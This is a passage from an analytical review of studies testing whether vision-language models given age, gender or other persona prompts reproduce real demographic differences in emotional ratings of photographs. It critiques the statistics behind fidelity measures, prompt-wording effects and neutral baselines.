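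Kurdi and colleagues asked raters how positive or negative the image itself was, not how it made them feel. The distinction could matter in a study of viewers' emotions, but they found no significant difference when they tried both wordings on 184 other people. OASIS also includes each person's individual ratings along with their age. The Nencki photographs come only with average ratings, so they can't show how old and young viewers differ on the same picture.

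The 17 models come from seven developers and include Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Luna Pro, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6, all much newer than the models in AesBiasBench. Each model rated each photograph four times, once with the default prompt and once each as someone aged 18 to 29, 30 to 59, and 60 or older. Ridoy and colleagues let the models give ratings to one decimal place. With whole numbers, the smallest possible change in a rating would have been larger than the largest age effect in the human data.

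### Estimating an age effect for each photograph

Only 25 of the 413 people who rated valence were 60 or older. Since each of them saw a single list, any one photograph has between five and nine older raters, too few for a reliable average. Ridoy and colleagues therefore used the ages of all 413 people at once and fitted this model:

y = α + βz + u + v + sz + ε

Here y is one person's rating of one photograph, and z is that person's age in standard deviations from the average (the average is 37 years and the standard deviation 12). For the photograph's list, α is the average rating and β is how much ratings rise or fall with age. The term u accounts for some people rating everything high, v accounts for some photographs being more pleasant than others, and ε is the remaining noise.

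The quantity of interest is s, the photograph's own age effect. If β is 0.02 and s is 0.10, a rater 12 years older than average will tend to rate this photograph 0.12 points higher than an average-aged rater would, but the typical photograph on the list only 0.02 points higher. A test that shuffled the raters' ages found evidence of such an effect on valence for 691 of the 900 photographs. For arousal it found only 59, so the arousal results can't support strong conclusions.

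The models' age effects are in the same units. Ridoy and colleagues placed the three personas at 23.5, 44.5 and 67 years and fitted a line through each model's three ratings of a photograph. The middle persona's age is so close to the average of the three that the slope depends almost entirely on the difference between the oldest and youngest personas' ratings. A one-point drop from the youngest persona to the oldest gives an effect of about −0.28 per standard deviation of age.

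They then subtracted the average effect on each list, so that a uniform shift counts neither for nor against a model. The remaining differences show whether the model raises and lowers the right pictures.

### Why pleasantness must come out of the comparison

Older raters tend to rate pleasant photographs higher than young raters do, and unpleasant ones lower. This human age effect correlates at 0.897 with how pleasant people in general find a photograph.

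Other data show the same pattern. In *Age-related differences in valence and arousal ratings of pictures*, Gruhn and Scheibe (2008) had 53 young and 53 older adults in Berlin rate photographs from a different collection of 504 on a nine-point scale. The older adults gave the pleasant pictures an average rating of 6.82, against 6.44 from the young adults, and the unpleasant ones 2.70, against 3.01. Older adults also gave more extreme ratings at both ends of the scale in a smaller pilot sample in *Modulation of Prepulse Inhibition and Startle Reflex by Emotions*. Earlier studies had mixed results, and several found no age difference, but Gruhn and Scheibe point out that most of them used only a few dozen pictures.

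Ridoy and colleagues measure fidelity with a partial correlation, to keep a model from scoring well on this pattern alone. They fit one curve, a + bH + cH², to the human age effects and another to the model's, where H is the photograph's average human rating. They then subtract each curve from the effects it was fitted to and correlate the remainders.

The control is arguably too strict. If older people do rate more extremely, a model that reproduces this pattern captures something true about them and should get credit for it. But these models do poorly even without the control. Their correlations with the human age effects range from −0.106 to 0.196, and they get the direction of the age difference right on only 43 to 60% of photographs.

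The figure of 0.897 is probably too high, though. The fitted model allows v and s to be correlated, so a photograph's average rating helps determine the estimate of its age effect. This is a sensible way to handle noisy data, but it pulls the estimates towards whatever pleasantness predicts. Ridoy and colleagues put the standard deviation of the age effects, comparing a 67-year-old with a 23.5-year-old, at 0.441 points before removing pleasantness and 0.281 after. Those figures imply a correlation between pleasantness and the true effects of

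√(1 − (0.281/0.441)²) ≈ 0.77.

That is still strong enough to justify the control.

Even a model that knew every true age effect could not score 1 on fidelity, because it would be compared with estimates that contain error. The highest score to expect is

√(Var(e) / (Var(e) + τ²)) = 0.595,

where e is the estimated age effect after removing pleasantness and τ² is the average squared uncertainty in the estimates. When Ridoy and colleagues instead split the raters into two halves and checked how well the halves agreed, they got a ceiling of 0.62. A fidelity of 0.30 would therefore be about half of what is attainable.

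### Accurate about people in general, wrong about age

With the default prompt, the models match pooled valence well, with a median correlation of 0.891 and a minimum of 0.837. But these correlations are weak evidence about age, because people of different ages mostly agree about which pictures are pleasant. In *A new type of pictorial database*, which covers simple two-colour silhouettes, the average valence ratings of Americans under 46 and those 46 and over correlate at 0.976.

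With the older persona, 16 of the 17 models give lower valence ratings on average than with the young persona, and the drop is statistically significant in 13. The largest drop is 0.226 points, in Qwen3-VL-235B. Real older raters gave ratings 0.111 points higher than young raters did, but the 95% interval runs from −0.05 to 0.29, so the true difference could be zero.

Fidelity ranges from −0.030 to 0.093. The best model, GLM-4.5V, reaches 16% of the ceiling, and the median model reaches 6%. Random variation in the ratings can't fully explain these low scores, because the models' age effects correlate with one another at 0.43 on average, and as closely between developers as within them. The models respond to "60 years old or older" in a common way that is almost unrelated to how the OASIS raters responded.

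The content of the pictures explains part of this common response. In OASIS, 167 photographs are flagged for sensitive content such as nudity, violence or injury. The table compares the older-minus-young difference in valence for people and for models.

| Photographs | Number | Human difference | 95% interval | Average model difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not sensitive, unpleasant | 194 | −0.11 | −0.36 to 0.20 | −0.04 |
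| Not sensitive, pleasant | 539 | +0.23 | 0.02 to 0.43 | −0.03 |
| Sensitive, unpleasant | 113 | −0.23 | −0.47 to 0.00 | −0.17 |
| Sensitive, pleasant | 54 | +0.44 | 0.10 to 0.86 | −0.85 |

On violent and distressing pictures, the models' ratings shift in the same direction as people's. On ordinary pictures they hardly shift on average, so they don't reproduce older raters' greater liking for the pleasant ones. The largest failure is on the 54 sensitive photographs that people rate as pleasant, most of which show nudity or erotic scenes. Older raters score these 0.443 points higher than young raters do, but the older persona lowers the models' scores by 0.845 points on average. Every model's scores fall, and even the smallest shift, −0.298 points, is well below the human interval.

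The size of that human difference is uncertain because it rests on 25 older people, who may not be typical of their age group. Kurdi and colleagues warned people before they joined the study that some of the images were sexually explicit, violent or traumatic, so older people who dislike such pictures may have stayed away. Those who took part were all doing paid tasks online. The Berlin ratings are a weak check here because Gruhn and Scheibe left out any picture that men and women rate very differently, which may have removed much of the erotic material. The models are clearly wrong about the older people in OASIS, but they may be less wrong about older people in general.

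### Whether the persona improves a prediction

A developer can't tell from a correlation whether to mention the viewer's age. To test whether doing so helps, Ridoy and colleagues used each model to predict the average rating that people aged 60 and over gave each photograph. They adjusted each model's ratings to the human scale, then compared the root-mean-square error of the default prompt with that of the older persona. This measure counts large errors more heavily than small ones.

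| Photographs | Median error, default | Median error, older persona | Models made worse | Models made better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 900 | 0.756 | 0.789 | 7 | 0 |
| Not sensitive | 0.730 | 0.733 | 1 | 2 |
| Sensitive, unpleasant | 0.923 | 0.914 | 2 | 4 |
| Sensitive, pleasant | 0.754 | 1.214 | 16 | 0 |

Most of the loss in accuracy comes from the 54 sensitive but pleasant photographs, which are 6% of the collection. For a family photo album, the older persona would have made almost no difference to accuracy, though improving accuracy is the reason to use it. On these data, a model that ignored the stated age would have predicted older viewers' judgements at least as well as most models that used it, and often better.

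The best predictor in the test was the average rating by people aged 18 to 29, with an error of 0.583. Ridoy and colleagues then added each model's predicted age adjustment to those ratings. The median error rose to 0.696, and the prediction got worse for all 17 models. This comparison tests the age adjustment separately from a model's ability to judge the pictures, because the starting ratings come from people and already predict well.

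Even a perfectly faithful persona would do little to predict how any one viewer reacts. People's ratings of the same OASIS photograph typically have a standard deviation of about 1.09 points, and the spread of age effects given above implies that the photograph's own age effect accounts for about 1% of this variation. That 1% could help someone forecast the average reaction of a large older audience, because individual differences cancel out in an average, but it would be almost no help in choosing a picture for one 70-year-old.

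### Retired people and cautious people

The models had to describe the emotion in a few words along with each rating, and these descriptions give a better idea of how they portray older people. Language about memory and nostalgia appears in 3.7% of descriptions under the young persona and 31.8% under the older one. Language about vulnerability, such as frailty, danger and worry, rises from 11.0% to 21.4%, while language about excitement falls from 15.7% to 6.4%. The word "grandchildren" appears in 194 of the older persona's descriptions and in none of the young persona's. The young persona also has mannerisms, such as "kinda", which appears in 347 of its descriptions and in none of the older persona's.

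The ratings sometimes follow the same pattern. GPT-5.6 Luna Pro rates a photograph of a cliff diver 6.0 when prompted as a young adult but 3.0 when prompted as an older one, and its description shifts to risk and safety. But older OASIS raters found that picture slightly more pleasant than young raters did.

The shift could reflect a stereotype of old age, or it could be a side effect of safety training, if mentioning an older person makes a model more careful. To separate these explanations, Ridoy and colleagues replaced the age with "a retired person" or "a cautious person" and ran six models on 300 of the photographs. "Retired" should reproduce the shift if it comes from ideas about later life, and "cautious" should reproduce it if it comes from general carefulness.

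| Median of six models | Older | Retired | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change from default, all photographs | −0.03 | +0.04 | −0.52 |
| Change from default, sensitive and pleasant | −0.76 | −0.68 | −1.46 |
| Correlation with the older persona's changes | | 0.75 | 0.46 |

The retired persona shifts the ratings of largely the same pictures as the older persona, by similar amounts, while the cautious persona lowers the ratings of all pictures. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, memory language appears in 57% of descriptions under the older persona, 70% under the retired persona and 1% under the cautious persona, where the descriptions mention vulnerability instead.

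The "retired" prompt still ends with an instruction to respond "from the perspective of someone in this age group", so the model has to infer an age from the word "retired". Ridoy and colleagues are therefore not quite right to describe the persona as having no age. The experiment shows that hinting at old age has much the same effect as stating it, and that carefulness alone does not produce the pattern.

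Showing that the response is a stereotype also requires the OASIS ratings, because the response must depend on the idea of later life and differ from how older people rated the pictures. The evidence for a stereotype is weakest for erotic pictures, where the cautious persona lowers ratings even more than the older persona does, so safety training could explain part of the drop.

### Attempts to repair the persona

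If the problem is a stereotype, telling the model to avoid stereotypes might fix it. Ridoy and colleagues tried this and several more elaborate methods with GPT-5.6 Luna Pro, again on 300 photographs. In the table, direction is the share of photographs on which the model's older-minus-young difference has the same sign as the human one, counting only photographs where the model's rating changed. Error is the average distance between the model's difference and the human difference, in rating points.

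| Method | Direction correct | Error | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary persona prompt | 39% | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| Instruction to avoid age stereotypes | 44% | 0.47 | 0.00 |
| Draft, critic and revision | 40% | 0.54 | −0.02 |
| Draft, critic and revision with human data | 71% | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| Human data with simulated panels | 88% | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Rule based on pleasantness alone | 95% | 0.14 | not applicable |

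Neither the instruction to avoid stereotypes nor a longer procedure made a significant difference. In the longer procedure, one step rated the picture in character, a second looked for stereotypes in the draft, and a third revised it. The second step flagged about 70% of the drafts, but the revisions mostly raised the older persona's ratings for all kinds of pictures. This removed the drop on erotic pictures but gave the model no information about where older people do differ, which it would need to replace a stereotype with something accurate.

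Neither of these two methods made GPT-5.6 Luna Pro's directions worse, since the model started with 39% correct. Ridoy and colleagues' summary makes the methods look harmful because it shows the share of correct directions falling from 51% to 42%, but 51% is the average for all 17 models.

Human data helped much more. For each picture, the system found the OASIS photographs with the most similar descriptions and gave the model the age differences in people's ratings of them. It excluded the picture itself and any others from the same list or on the same theme. The best version also simulated five varied raters for each age group, then adjusted the result, starting from the model's default rating. On the sensitive but pleasant pictures in this set, people's ratings rose by 0.24 points with age. The methods with human data gave increases of 0.12 to 0.17, whereas the ordinary persona prompt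 gave a drop of about half a point.

The gain in fidelity was smaller than it first seemed. Ridoy and colleagues picked the best of six methods on those 300 photographs, which favours a method that did well by chance. When they ran the same method unchanged on the other 600, its fidelity fell from 0.27 to 0.105. That is still above the ordinary persona prompt, which scored −0.025 on the same photographs, but less than a fifth of the ceiling.

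The rule in the last row of the table is a curve that predicts the age difference in a photograph's ratings from its average human rating. It was fitted on the other three lists and uses no language model. On the 600 new photographs, it got the direction right 94.3% of the time, compared with 85.3% for the best other method, and its error was 0.133, compared with 0.210. Much of the apparent success of human data therefore comes from learning one general fact, that older people rate more extremely.

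However, the comparison favours the rule, which uses people's average rating of the picture it is predicting. The model is never given that rating. The rule also benefits from the way the human age effects lean towards pleasantness. Ridoy and colleagues calculate that the true direction of the age effect would match the estimated direction on only 85% of photographs, yet the rule matches it on 88% of all 300. No rule can be more accurate about age than the true directions themselves, so part of its score must come from how the effects were estimated.

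A developer without human ratings could apply the rule to the model's own default rating, which correlates with human ratings at about 0.89. Ridoy and colleagues didn't try this. It would be a simple alternative to a persona prompt and, based on these figures, would probably predict older viewers' ratings better.

### Larger models respond more, but not more faithfully

Li and colleagues found that one measure of bias fell as InternVL2.5 models grew. The Qwen3-VL family seems to show the opposite. The three Qwen3-VL models share a developer, a generation and a training recipe, so comparing them isolates the effect of size better than comparing models from different companies.

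| Model | Valence change, older minus young | Emotion labels changed | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | −0.020 | 105 | 0.001 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | −0.219 | 202 | 0.002 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | −0.226 | 208 | 0.072 |

The average change in valence grows more than tenfold from the smallest model to the largest, and roughly twice as many photographs get a different emotion label, but fidelity stays within sampling error of zero.

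These results don't contradict Li and colleagues' trend. The model families and tasks are different, and the age bands in AesBiasBench stop at 40. Most of the average valence shift in these models appears only between the middle-aged persona and the one aged 60 or older, so a benchmark without older personas would miss most of the effect that grows with size in Qwen3-VL. The frequency measure in AesBiasBench also compares only totals.

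Both trends describe how much a model responds, not whether its response is right. A larger model might change less because it has learned to ignore a detail that seems irrelevant, or more because it follows instructions better. Across all 17 models, the size of the average shift is unrelated to fidelity (r = −0.04). Qwen3-VL gets less fair as it grows if Li and colleagues are right that less change is fairer, but it gets neither clearly better nor clearly worse at matching real viewers.

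There is little evidence that the response generally grows with model size. Nearly all the growth in Qwen3-VL's response comes between 8 and 32 billion parameters, and the next model, which is seven times as large, adds almost nothing. Newer training can also undo the effect at a similar size. Qwen3.8-27B has an average shift of only −0.006, and the shift shrinks from −0.157 in Gemma 3 to −0.057 in Gemma 4.

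### How much can rest on 25 older raters

Low fidelity could mean that the models are wrong about age or that the human age effects are too noisy to match. Ridoy and colleagues checked the second possibility by resampling the raters and photographs 1,000 times and re-estimating everything each time. None of the 17 intervals for fidelity lay entirely above zero, and the highest upper limit was 0.187. The best model's score stayed between 0.083 and 0.102 whichever older rater was left out.

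They also ran the analysis on simulated models whose true fidelity they had set. When the true fidelity was 0.20, the analysis detected it 92% of the time. When it was 0.30, a score as low as the best model's 0.093 occurred in only 1.7% of runs. The study can therefore rule out a good match for every model, but not a weak one. A true fidelity of 0.15 would typically give a score of about 0.08, close to the best models' scores.

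These checks address the number of raters better than their ages. The human age effect is a straight line fitted to 413 people, 388 of them under 60, so it mostly describes how ratings change between early adulthood and late middle age, whereas the models were asked about people over 60. Comparing raters over and under 60 directly can't settle the matter, because the reliability of that comparison is close to zero. Splitting at 50 gives 78 older raters and a usable ceiling of 0.52, and the median fidelity is 0.003. The older persona predicts the over-50s' ratings worse than the default prompt does in 10 of the 17 models, and better in none. This comparison is the best evidence that the result doesn't depend on a handful of people.

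If people's reactions stayed the same until 60 and then changed abruptly, even a perfect model would score only between 0.10 and 0.19 in this design. Ridoy and colleagues reject this possibility because the age effects would then vary far less from picture to picture than they do, with a standard deviation of 0.016 instead of 0.106. An abrupt change therefore can't be the full explanation, but reactions could still change gradually through adulthood and then change further after 60, perhaps linked to retirement or bereavement. The study could barely detect that later change.

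The shortage of older raters limits only the age comparison. Ridoy and colleagues did not test gender, but the OASIS raters include 420 women and 398 men, so the same method could compare the model's ratings under a female persona with the women's ratings, using far more data.

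## The case that the effect is small or depends on wording

Li and colleagues disagree with Ridoy and colleagues about how a vision-language model should respond to a demographic descriptor, but both groups found responses large enough to matter. Other experiments found much smaller effects. When Nowicki and colleagues gave two models each human rater's background, the models' predictions of that rater's emotions improved little and sometimes got worse. GPT-4o gave similar ratings whichever person the prompt told it to be. Even in the age study, stating the same age differently could remove most of a shift or turn a fall into a rise.

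### Adding a rater's background to the prompt

Nowicki and colleagues ran their test on LAI-GAI, a library of 480 AI-generated images designed to evoke 12 emotions. Between 50 and 70 people rated each image on 18 seven-point scales, which cover the 12 emotions, pleasantness, arousal and the urge to approach or avoid. The library also includes each rater's age, gender and country, and how strongly they felt the target emotion before seeing the image.

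The two models, Gemma 3 27B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each made four predictions for every human rating, one without background information about the rater and three with it. The demographic version gave age, gender and country, the emotional version gave only the rater's earlier feeling, and the full version gave all the background information. The prompts told the model to act as an affective scientist and predict how an average person with a similar profile would respond, rather than to take on the rater's persona.

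The results are given as Cohen's d, here the change in prediction error divided by a standard deviation. A positive value means the background made predictions more accurate, and 0.2 is conventionally a small effect. With the full background, predictions of arousal improved by 0.34 for Gemma and 0.12 for Gemini, and Gemini's predictions of amusement and joy improved by about 0.10. For excitement, fear and neutral feeling, the background sometimes helped one model and hurt the other. Demographics alone generally made predictions less accurate. Gemma's predictions worsened for disgust (−0.21) and sadness (−0.27), and Gemini's worsened by less.

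The improvement on arousal probably has little to do with demographics, which on their own left arousal predictions unchanged or worse. It more likely came from including the rater's earlier feeling, since someone already agitated tends to report agitation after almost any picture. Nowicki and colleagues call the test an exploratory pilot that can't support strong conclusions, because it covers two models and one set of images.

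Any gains from adding descriptors should also be small, because age explains only about 1% of the variation between people's ratings of an OASIS photograph. Even perfect use of age would cut a model's typical error by about half a percent, and if gender and country matter about as much, all three together would barely improve its predictions. Losses in accuracy are more informative, because a descriptor that the model ignored could not make its predictions worse.

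A separate test of prompt wording supports the view that stating a gender has very little effect. Nowicki and colleagues tested 13 variants of their basic prompt, each with one element changed, and measured the average error. In two of them, they replaced "You are an affective scientist" with "You are a man" or "You are a woman". The table shows some of the results for Gemma 3 27B. IAPS is the International Affective Picture System, an older set of photographs with a nine-point scale, and NAPS is the Nencki set.

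| Change to the prompt | IAPS | LAI-GAI | NAPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.409 | 0.753 | 1.066 |
| "You are a man" | 1.374 | 0.744 | 1.023 |
| "You are a woman" | 1.377 | 0.745 | 1.036 |
| Use the top of the scale sparingly | 1.165 | 0.671 | 0.965 |
| Don't default to the midpoint | 1.506 | 0.790 | 1.141 |

The errors for the man and the woman differ by at most 0.013 points, and in Qwen2.5-VL-7B by at most 0.008. Two instructions on using the scale, neither mentioning a person, produce errors that differ by 0.34 points on IAPS. The correlation with human ratings barely changes, so these instructions mostly raise or lower the model's scores without changing how it ranks the pictures. Nowicki and colleagues conclude that wording has no meaningful effect on the quality of predictions. This is fair for the rankings but too strong for the errors, since asking Gemma to give high scores sparingly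 reduces its error on IAPS by 17%.

However, all 13 variants ask how an average person would feel. A model that follows the prompt should therefore give the same rating whether it answers as a man or as a woman, so the result is little evidence of how a model responds when asked for a woman's own reaction. It is modest evidence against the idea that any mention of gender distorts a model's judgement.

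### Seventy-eight stand-ins for real raters

A persona can also describe a particular person in more detail. In *Demographic Prompting Fails to Bridge the Individual Variability Gap*, Ashcraft, Norman-Tenazas and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o stand in for 78 of the 822 people who rated OASIS. Each prompt gave the model an invented name and the real participant's age, gender, politics, race, education and income. One stand-in was Scot Hoover, a moderately liberal White man of 29 with a college degree and a household income below $25,000. GPT-4o then rated the photographs that the participant had rated, except for some violent or sexually explicit ones that its content policy blocked.

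Averaged over people, the stand-ins' ratings correlated with the human ratings at 0.8. The correlation between one person and their own stand-in was lower, with a median of 0.71 for valence and 0.44 for arousal. The stand-ins also agreed with one another far more than the people did. Adding the demographic details made GPT-4o's ratings slightly more varied than they were without them, but nowhere near as varied as the human ratings. (One sentence in the paper has this the wrong way round, but the plot and the conclusion are clear.)

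Ashcraft and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o represents individuals poorly. For valence, this is harsher than the numbers require. Average valence in OASIS has a standard deviation of about 1.23 points from picture to picture, and individual ratings of one picture have a standard deviation of about 1.09. A typical rater's scores should therefore correlate with the true averages at about

1.23 / √(1.23² + 1.09²) ≈ 0.75.

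This is only a rough figure for the photographs GPT-4o rated, because the blocked ones include some of the most extreme. Still, a correlation of 0.71 is close to what someone would get by predicting the crowd's average for everybody. Each of the 78 stand-ins seems to approximate the average person's ratings rather than those of the individual it was meant to represent.

That supports the view that descriptors have little effect, at least in GPT-4o. Swapping stand-ins between participants would test this directly. If Scot Hoover's ratings predict another participant's ratings as well as that participant's own stand-in does, the biography has added nothing to the prediction. Ashcraft and colleagues report how similar the stand-ins are to one another but not the result of such a swap.

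### A half-point shift that leaves the error unchanged

One objection to Nowicki and colleagues is that they measured the accuracy of the predictions, not how far the ratings moved. A model can change every rating and still be wrong by the same amount on average. For example, an older persona could lower a model's valence ratings of four photographs by half a point each without changing its average error.

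| Photograph | Older viewers | Model, default | Model, older persona | Error, default | Error, older persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beach | 6.0 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Wedding | 5.5 | 6.5 | 6.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Thunderstorm | 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Dentist's chair | 3.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Average | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The persona lowers the model's rating of every picture by half a point. This brings the ratings closer to those of older viewers on the wedding and the thunderstorm and further from them on the other two, so the average error does not change. Someone who measures only the average error may decide that the persona has no effect.

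A clear change in average error shows that the ratings moved, because the average error can't change by more than the average size of the shift in ratings. Gemma's worse predictions of disgust and sadness are therefore evidence that it responds to demographics, even though they appear in a paper that found small effects.

The choice of error measure matters too. The root-mean-square error, which Ridoy and colleagues used for their prediction test, rises from 1.00 to 1.12 in the example. If e is the default prompt's error on a picture and s is the shift that the persona causes, the mean squared error with the persona is

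mean(e²) + 2 × mean(es) + mean(s²).

When the shifts are unrelated to the errors, the middle term is zero and the persona adds the average squared shift to the total. A persona that moves ratings at random therefore always increases the error on this measure, and it must correct existing errors to offset that increase. The mean absolute error that Nowicki and colleagues used is less sensitive to such shifts, and in the example it shows no increase.

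Something similar happened with real photographs. Ridoy and colleagues gave six models 450 pictures from the Nencki set, which mostly young adults had rated, and compared the default prompt with a young-adult persona. The persona fits those raters well, so it should have improved the models' predictions if it conveyed anything useful. It changed the emotion label on 9 to 18% of the pictures, depending on the model, but did not measurably improve any model's valence predictions, and Qwen3-VL-235B's error rose by 0.073 points. The labels and valence ratings are separate outputs, so the match with the example is imperfect, but a benchmark that reported only valence error would have missed all the changed labels.

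This reply works only against the claim that models barely respond to descriptors. The null result still matters to someone choosing pictures for a care home, who wants better predictions and can't use a half-point shift that doesn't reduce the error.

### How much the question's wording changes the answer

A second argument is that a model's answers depend so much on phrasing that a benchmark with one fixed prompt reveals little about demographics. *Ask Me Again Differently* (Malik, Abdullah and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence that phrasing matters. Its benchmark, GRAS, concerns the person in the picture rather than a descriptor in the prompt. It contains 5,010 photographs of faces and questions about 100 personality traits that nobody can see in a face, such as loyalty. Each question comes in five forms, including "Is the person in the image loyal?", "Do you think the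 person is loyal?" and "Does the person look loyal?" GRAS measures the probability that the model answers "Yes".

Malik and colleagues found that the probability of a "Yes" answer depended on the form of the question in all five models they tested. They conclude that a bias test with only one form of a question can mislead. The advice is sensible, but their test does not fully support it. It measures whether the probability of "Yes" differs between forms, whereas bias is a difference between groups. If one form gets "Yes" for 30% of women and 40% of men, and another gets it for 50% and 60%, the wording has changed the answers by 20 percentage points, but the gap between men and women is still 10 points. They would need to show that the gap itself changes.

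The five forms aren't quite equivalent either. A careful person could agree that a stranger looks arrogant but refuse to say that the stranger is arrogant, so a model that treats the two questions differently is interpreting them correctly.

Using several wordings can also inflate the measured bias if the scoring is careless. The GRAS Bias Score counts a trait as biased if the groups differ significantly under any of the five forms, and averages the count over gender, race, age and skin tone. Malik and colleagues treat 0 as the score of an unbiased model, but each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. With five independent tests, the chance of at least one is

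1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23,

so a model with no bias at all could score about 23. The forms share the same photographs, which makes the tests less than independent and the expected score lower, though still at least 5. The models scored between 98 and 100, so false alarms can't explain the result. The size of the sample helps explain it, however. With 1,785 photographs of each gender, a difference of only 0.07 standard deviations is significant. The score shows that differences exist for nearly every trait, not that they are large.

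Persona prompts vary in more ways than these questions do. For *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz and colleagues collected the original prompts from 47 studies of language models and found that they differed mainly in how the model takes on the role and which words signal the group. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, also a study of text, compares six ways of conveying the same persona to seven models. An image study that uses a single prompt tests only one of many possible combinations.

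### Seven ways to state an age

Ridoy and colleagues tested this for image ratings, which is unusual. They had five models rate 300 photographs again using seven variations of their persona prompt. The table shows the median older-minus-young difference in valence across the models, for all 300 photographs and for the 17 of these that are both sensitive and pleasant. The last column shows the correlation across photographs between the shifts under the new format and those under the original.

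| Format | All photographs | Sensitive and pleasant | Correlation with original shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | −0.065 | −0.812 | |
| Reason before answering | −0.031 | −0.865 | 0.67 |
| Ratings only, no description | −0.096 | −0.600 | 0.67 |
| "Answer as a person who is" this age | −0.099 | −0.753 | 0.70 |
| "Take the perspective of" an adult of this age | −0.069 | −0.759 | 0.77 |
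| Exact age instead of an age band | −0.047 | −0.712 | 0.73 |
| Age in the system prompt | −0.090 | −0.765 | 0.74 |
| Interview | −0.024 | −0.065 | 0.17 |

In the interview format, which comes from Lutz and colleagues, an interviewer asks the interviewee's age, gets an answer, and then asks them to do the next task. The age is the same as in the exact-age format, yet the drop on the sensitive but pleasant pictures almost disappears. In Qwen3-VL-235B, it shrinks from 1.476 points to 0.053.

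The study's best evidence that the effect is an artefact of wording comes from erotic pictures. Old age affects the model's judgements of them when the prompt asks it to imagine being old, but the effect nearly vanishes when the viewer's age comes up in conversation. If the model consistently associated old age with a particular response to these pictures, the effect should appear in both cases.

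But the interview changes more than how the age is stated, although Ridoy and colleagues describe each format as changing a single element. It drops the instruction to respond from the perspective of an age group, which the original prompt gives for both the ratings and the description. It also asks the interviewee to "answer the next task as yourself". A model could reasonably take "yourself" to mean the model, or treat the interview as background unrelated to the rating. The shift may have disappeared because the models stopped responding as members of the age group. Restoring the perspective instruction within the interview format would show which change mattered.

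The median correlations in the last column make the other six formats look more consistent than they are. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, the correlations with the original shifts range from 0.79 to 0.93, so it changes its ratings of nearly the same pictures however the prompt states the age. The range is only 0.17 to 0.32 in GPT-5.6 Luna Pro and 0.17 to 0.44 in Llama 4 Scout, so for these two models a paraphrase with the same meaning largely changes which pictures the persona affects. Some of this may be variation between runs of the same prompt, but the comparison doesn't include a rerun of the original prompt to measure it.

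For arousal, the wording can even change the direction of the effect. When told to imagine being the viewer, as in the original prompt, all 17 models give lower arousal ratings for the older persona than for the young one. Ridoy and colleagues also tried a third-person prompt about how strong a response the picture produces in an adult of a given age. Only two of the six models tested with it still gave lower ratings for older adults, and two gave significantly higher ones. Across all 900 photographs, Qwen3-VL-32B's arousal ratings fall by 0.295 points when it is told to imagine being over 60 but rise by 0.130 when it is asked how someone over 60 would feel. The third-person prompt also used a system message and requested each rating separately, so the change of person may not explain the different results. Ridoy and colleagues sensibly limit their claim about arousal to first-person prompts.

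The valence results are much harder to attribute to wording. On the sensitive but pleasant pictures, the older persona lowers the average rating in all 35 combinations of model and new format, including the interview. In the third-person test, all six models also give lower valence ratings for older adults across the 300 photographs, usually by a wider margin than with the original prompt. Random sensitivity to phrasing should raise ratings about as often as it lowers them, so something about the stated age determines the direction of the change, although the wording strongly affects its size.

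None of the seven new formats made the shifts clearly more accurate than the original format did, and fidelity was not clearly above zero for any model in any new format. With only 300 photographs, a small improvement could have gone unnoticed.

### Why the studies find effects of different sizes

The studies differ in almost every choice that could affect the result.

| Study | What the prompt asks for | Form of the answer | What the study measures | Models |
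|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | An answer as someone of a given gender, age or education | One of three or eight labels | Changes in the totals and in the fit with groups | 19 |
| Nowicki and colleagues | An estimate for an average person with the rater's background | Average of 50 whole-number ratings | Change in prediction error | 2 |
| Ashcraft and colleagues | Ratings as a named individual | Whole number from 1 to 7 | Correlation with that individual | 1 |
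| Ridoy and colleagues | A rating as someone in a given age band | Number from 1 to 7, with one decimal place | Change in ratings and its match with human age differences | 17 |

The same effect can look large or small depending on the answer format. If a model gives "awe" and "contentment" almost equal probability, a descriptor that shifts those probabilities slightly can change the label, and the study records a different emotion. On a whole-number scale, rounding usually hides small changes. Repeated sampling avoids much of this problem, so rounding is a better explanation for the similar ratings of GPT-4o's stand-ins than for the small effects in LAI-GAI.

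The choice of trait also matters. The valence shift in the age study comes mostly from the oldest persona and a small share of the pictures, so a study with younger personas or without erotic pictures would miss much of it. GPT-4o's content policy blocked some of the erotic pictures in Ashcraft and colleagues' study, and Gemini 2.5 Flash refused to rate 15 of the LAI-GAI images.

Differences between models can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma 3 27B was tested in two of the studies. In the age study, its average valence rating falls by only 0.157 points between the young and older personas. But the change varies widely from picture to picture, with a standard deviation of 0.75 points, which is 1.7 times the spread of the human age effects. The model responds strongly to a stated age, but its fidelity is 0.009, so its changes have almost nothing to do with how people of different ages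 rated the pictures. If it responds to the LAI-GAI raters' ages in the same way, many of its changes will cancel out in the average error, which would produce roughly the result that Nowicki and colleagues found. They could check this by reporting how much individual ratings changed, since they have the predictions with and without each rater's background.

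## Whether a prompt without a descriptor is a neutral baseline

Measuring a descriptor's effect requires answers to another prompt for comparison. GPT-5.1 labels 46.5% of a set of street photographs unsafe when prompted to answer as a woman. This figure alone does not show whether the word "female" raised the rate, lowered it or had no effect. Most researchers compare such a figure with the rate under the default prompt, assuming that a prompt without a descriptor favours no demographic group.

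A prompt without a descriptor may not be a neutral baseline, for two reasons. A model must still give an answer when the prompt names no viewer, and that answer may reflect some people's judgements more than others' because of its training data. Removing the persona also changes the task from imitating someone to judging the picture, so the answers may differ for reasons unrelated to gender or age. Both problems arise in the street-safety study by Beneduce and colleagues, who call their default prompt "Neutral" but conclude that its answers come closest to those of a middle-aged man.

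### Safe or unsafe in 56 cities

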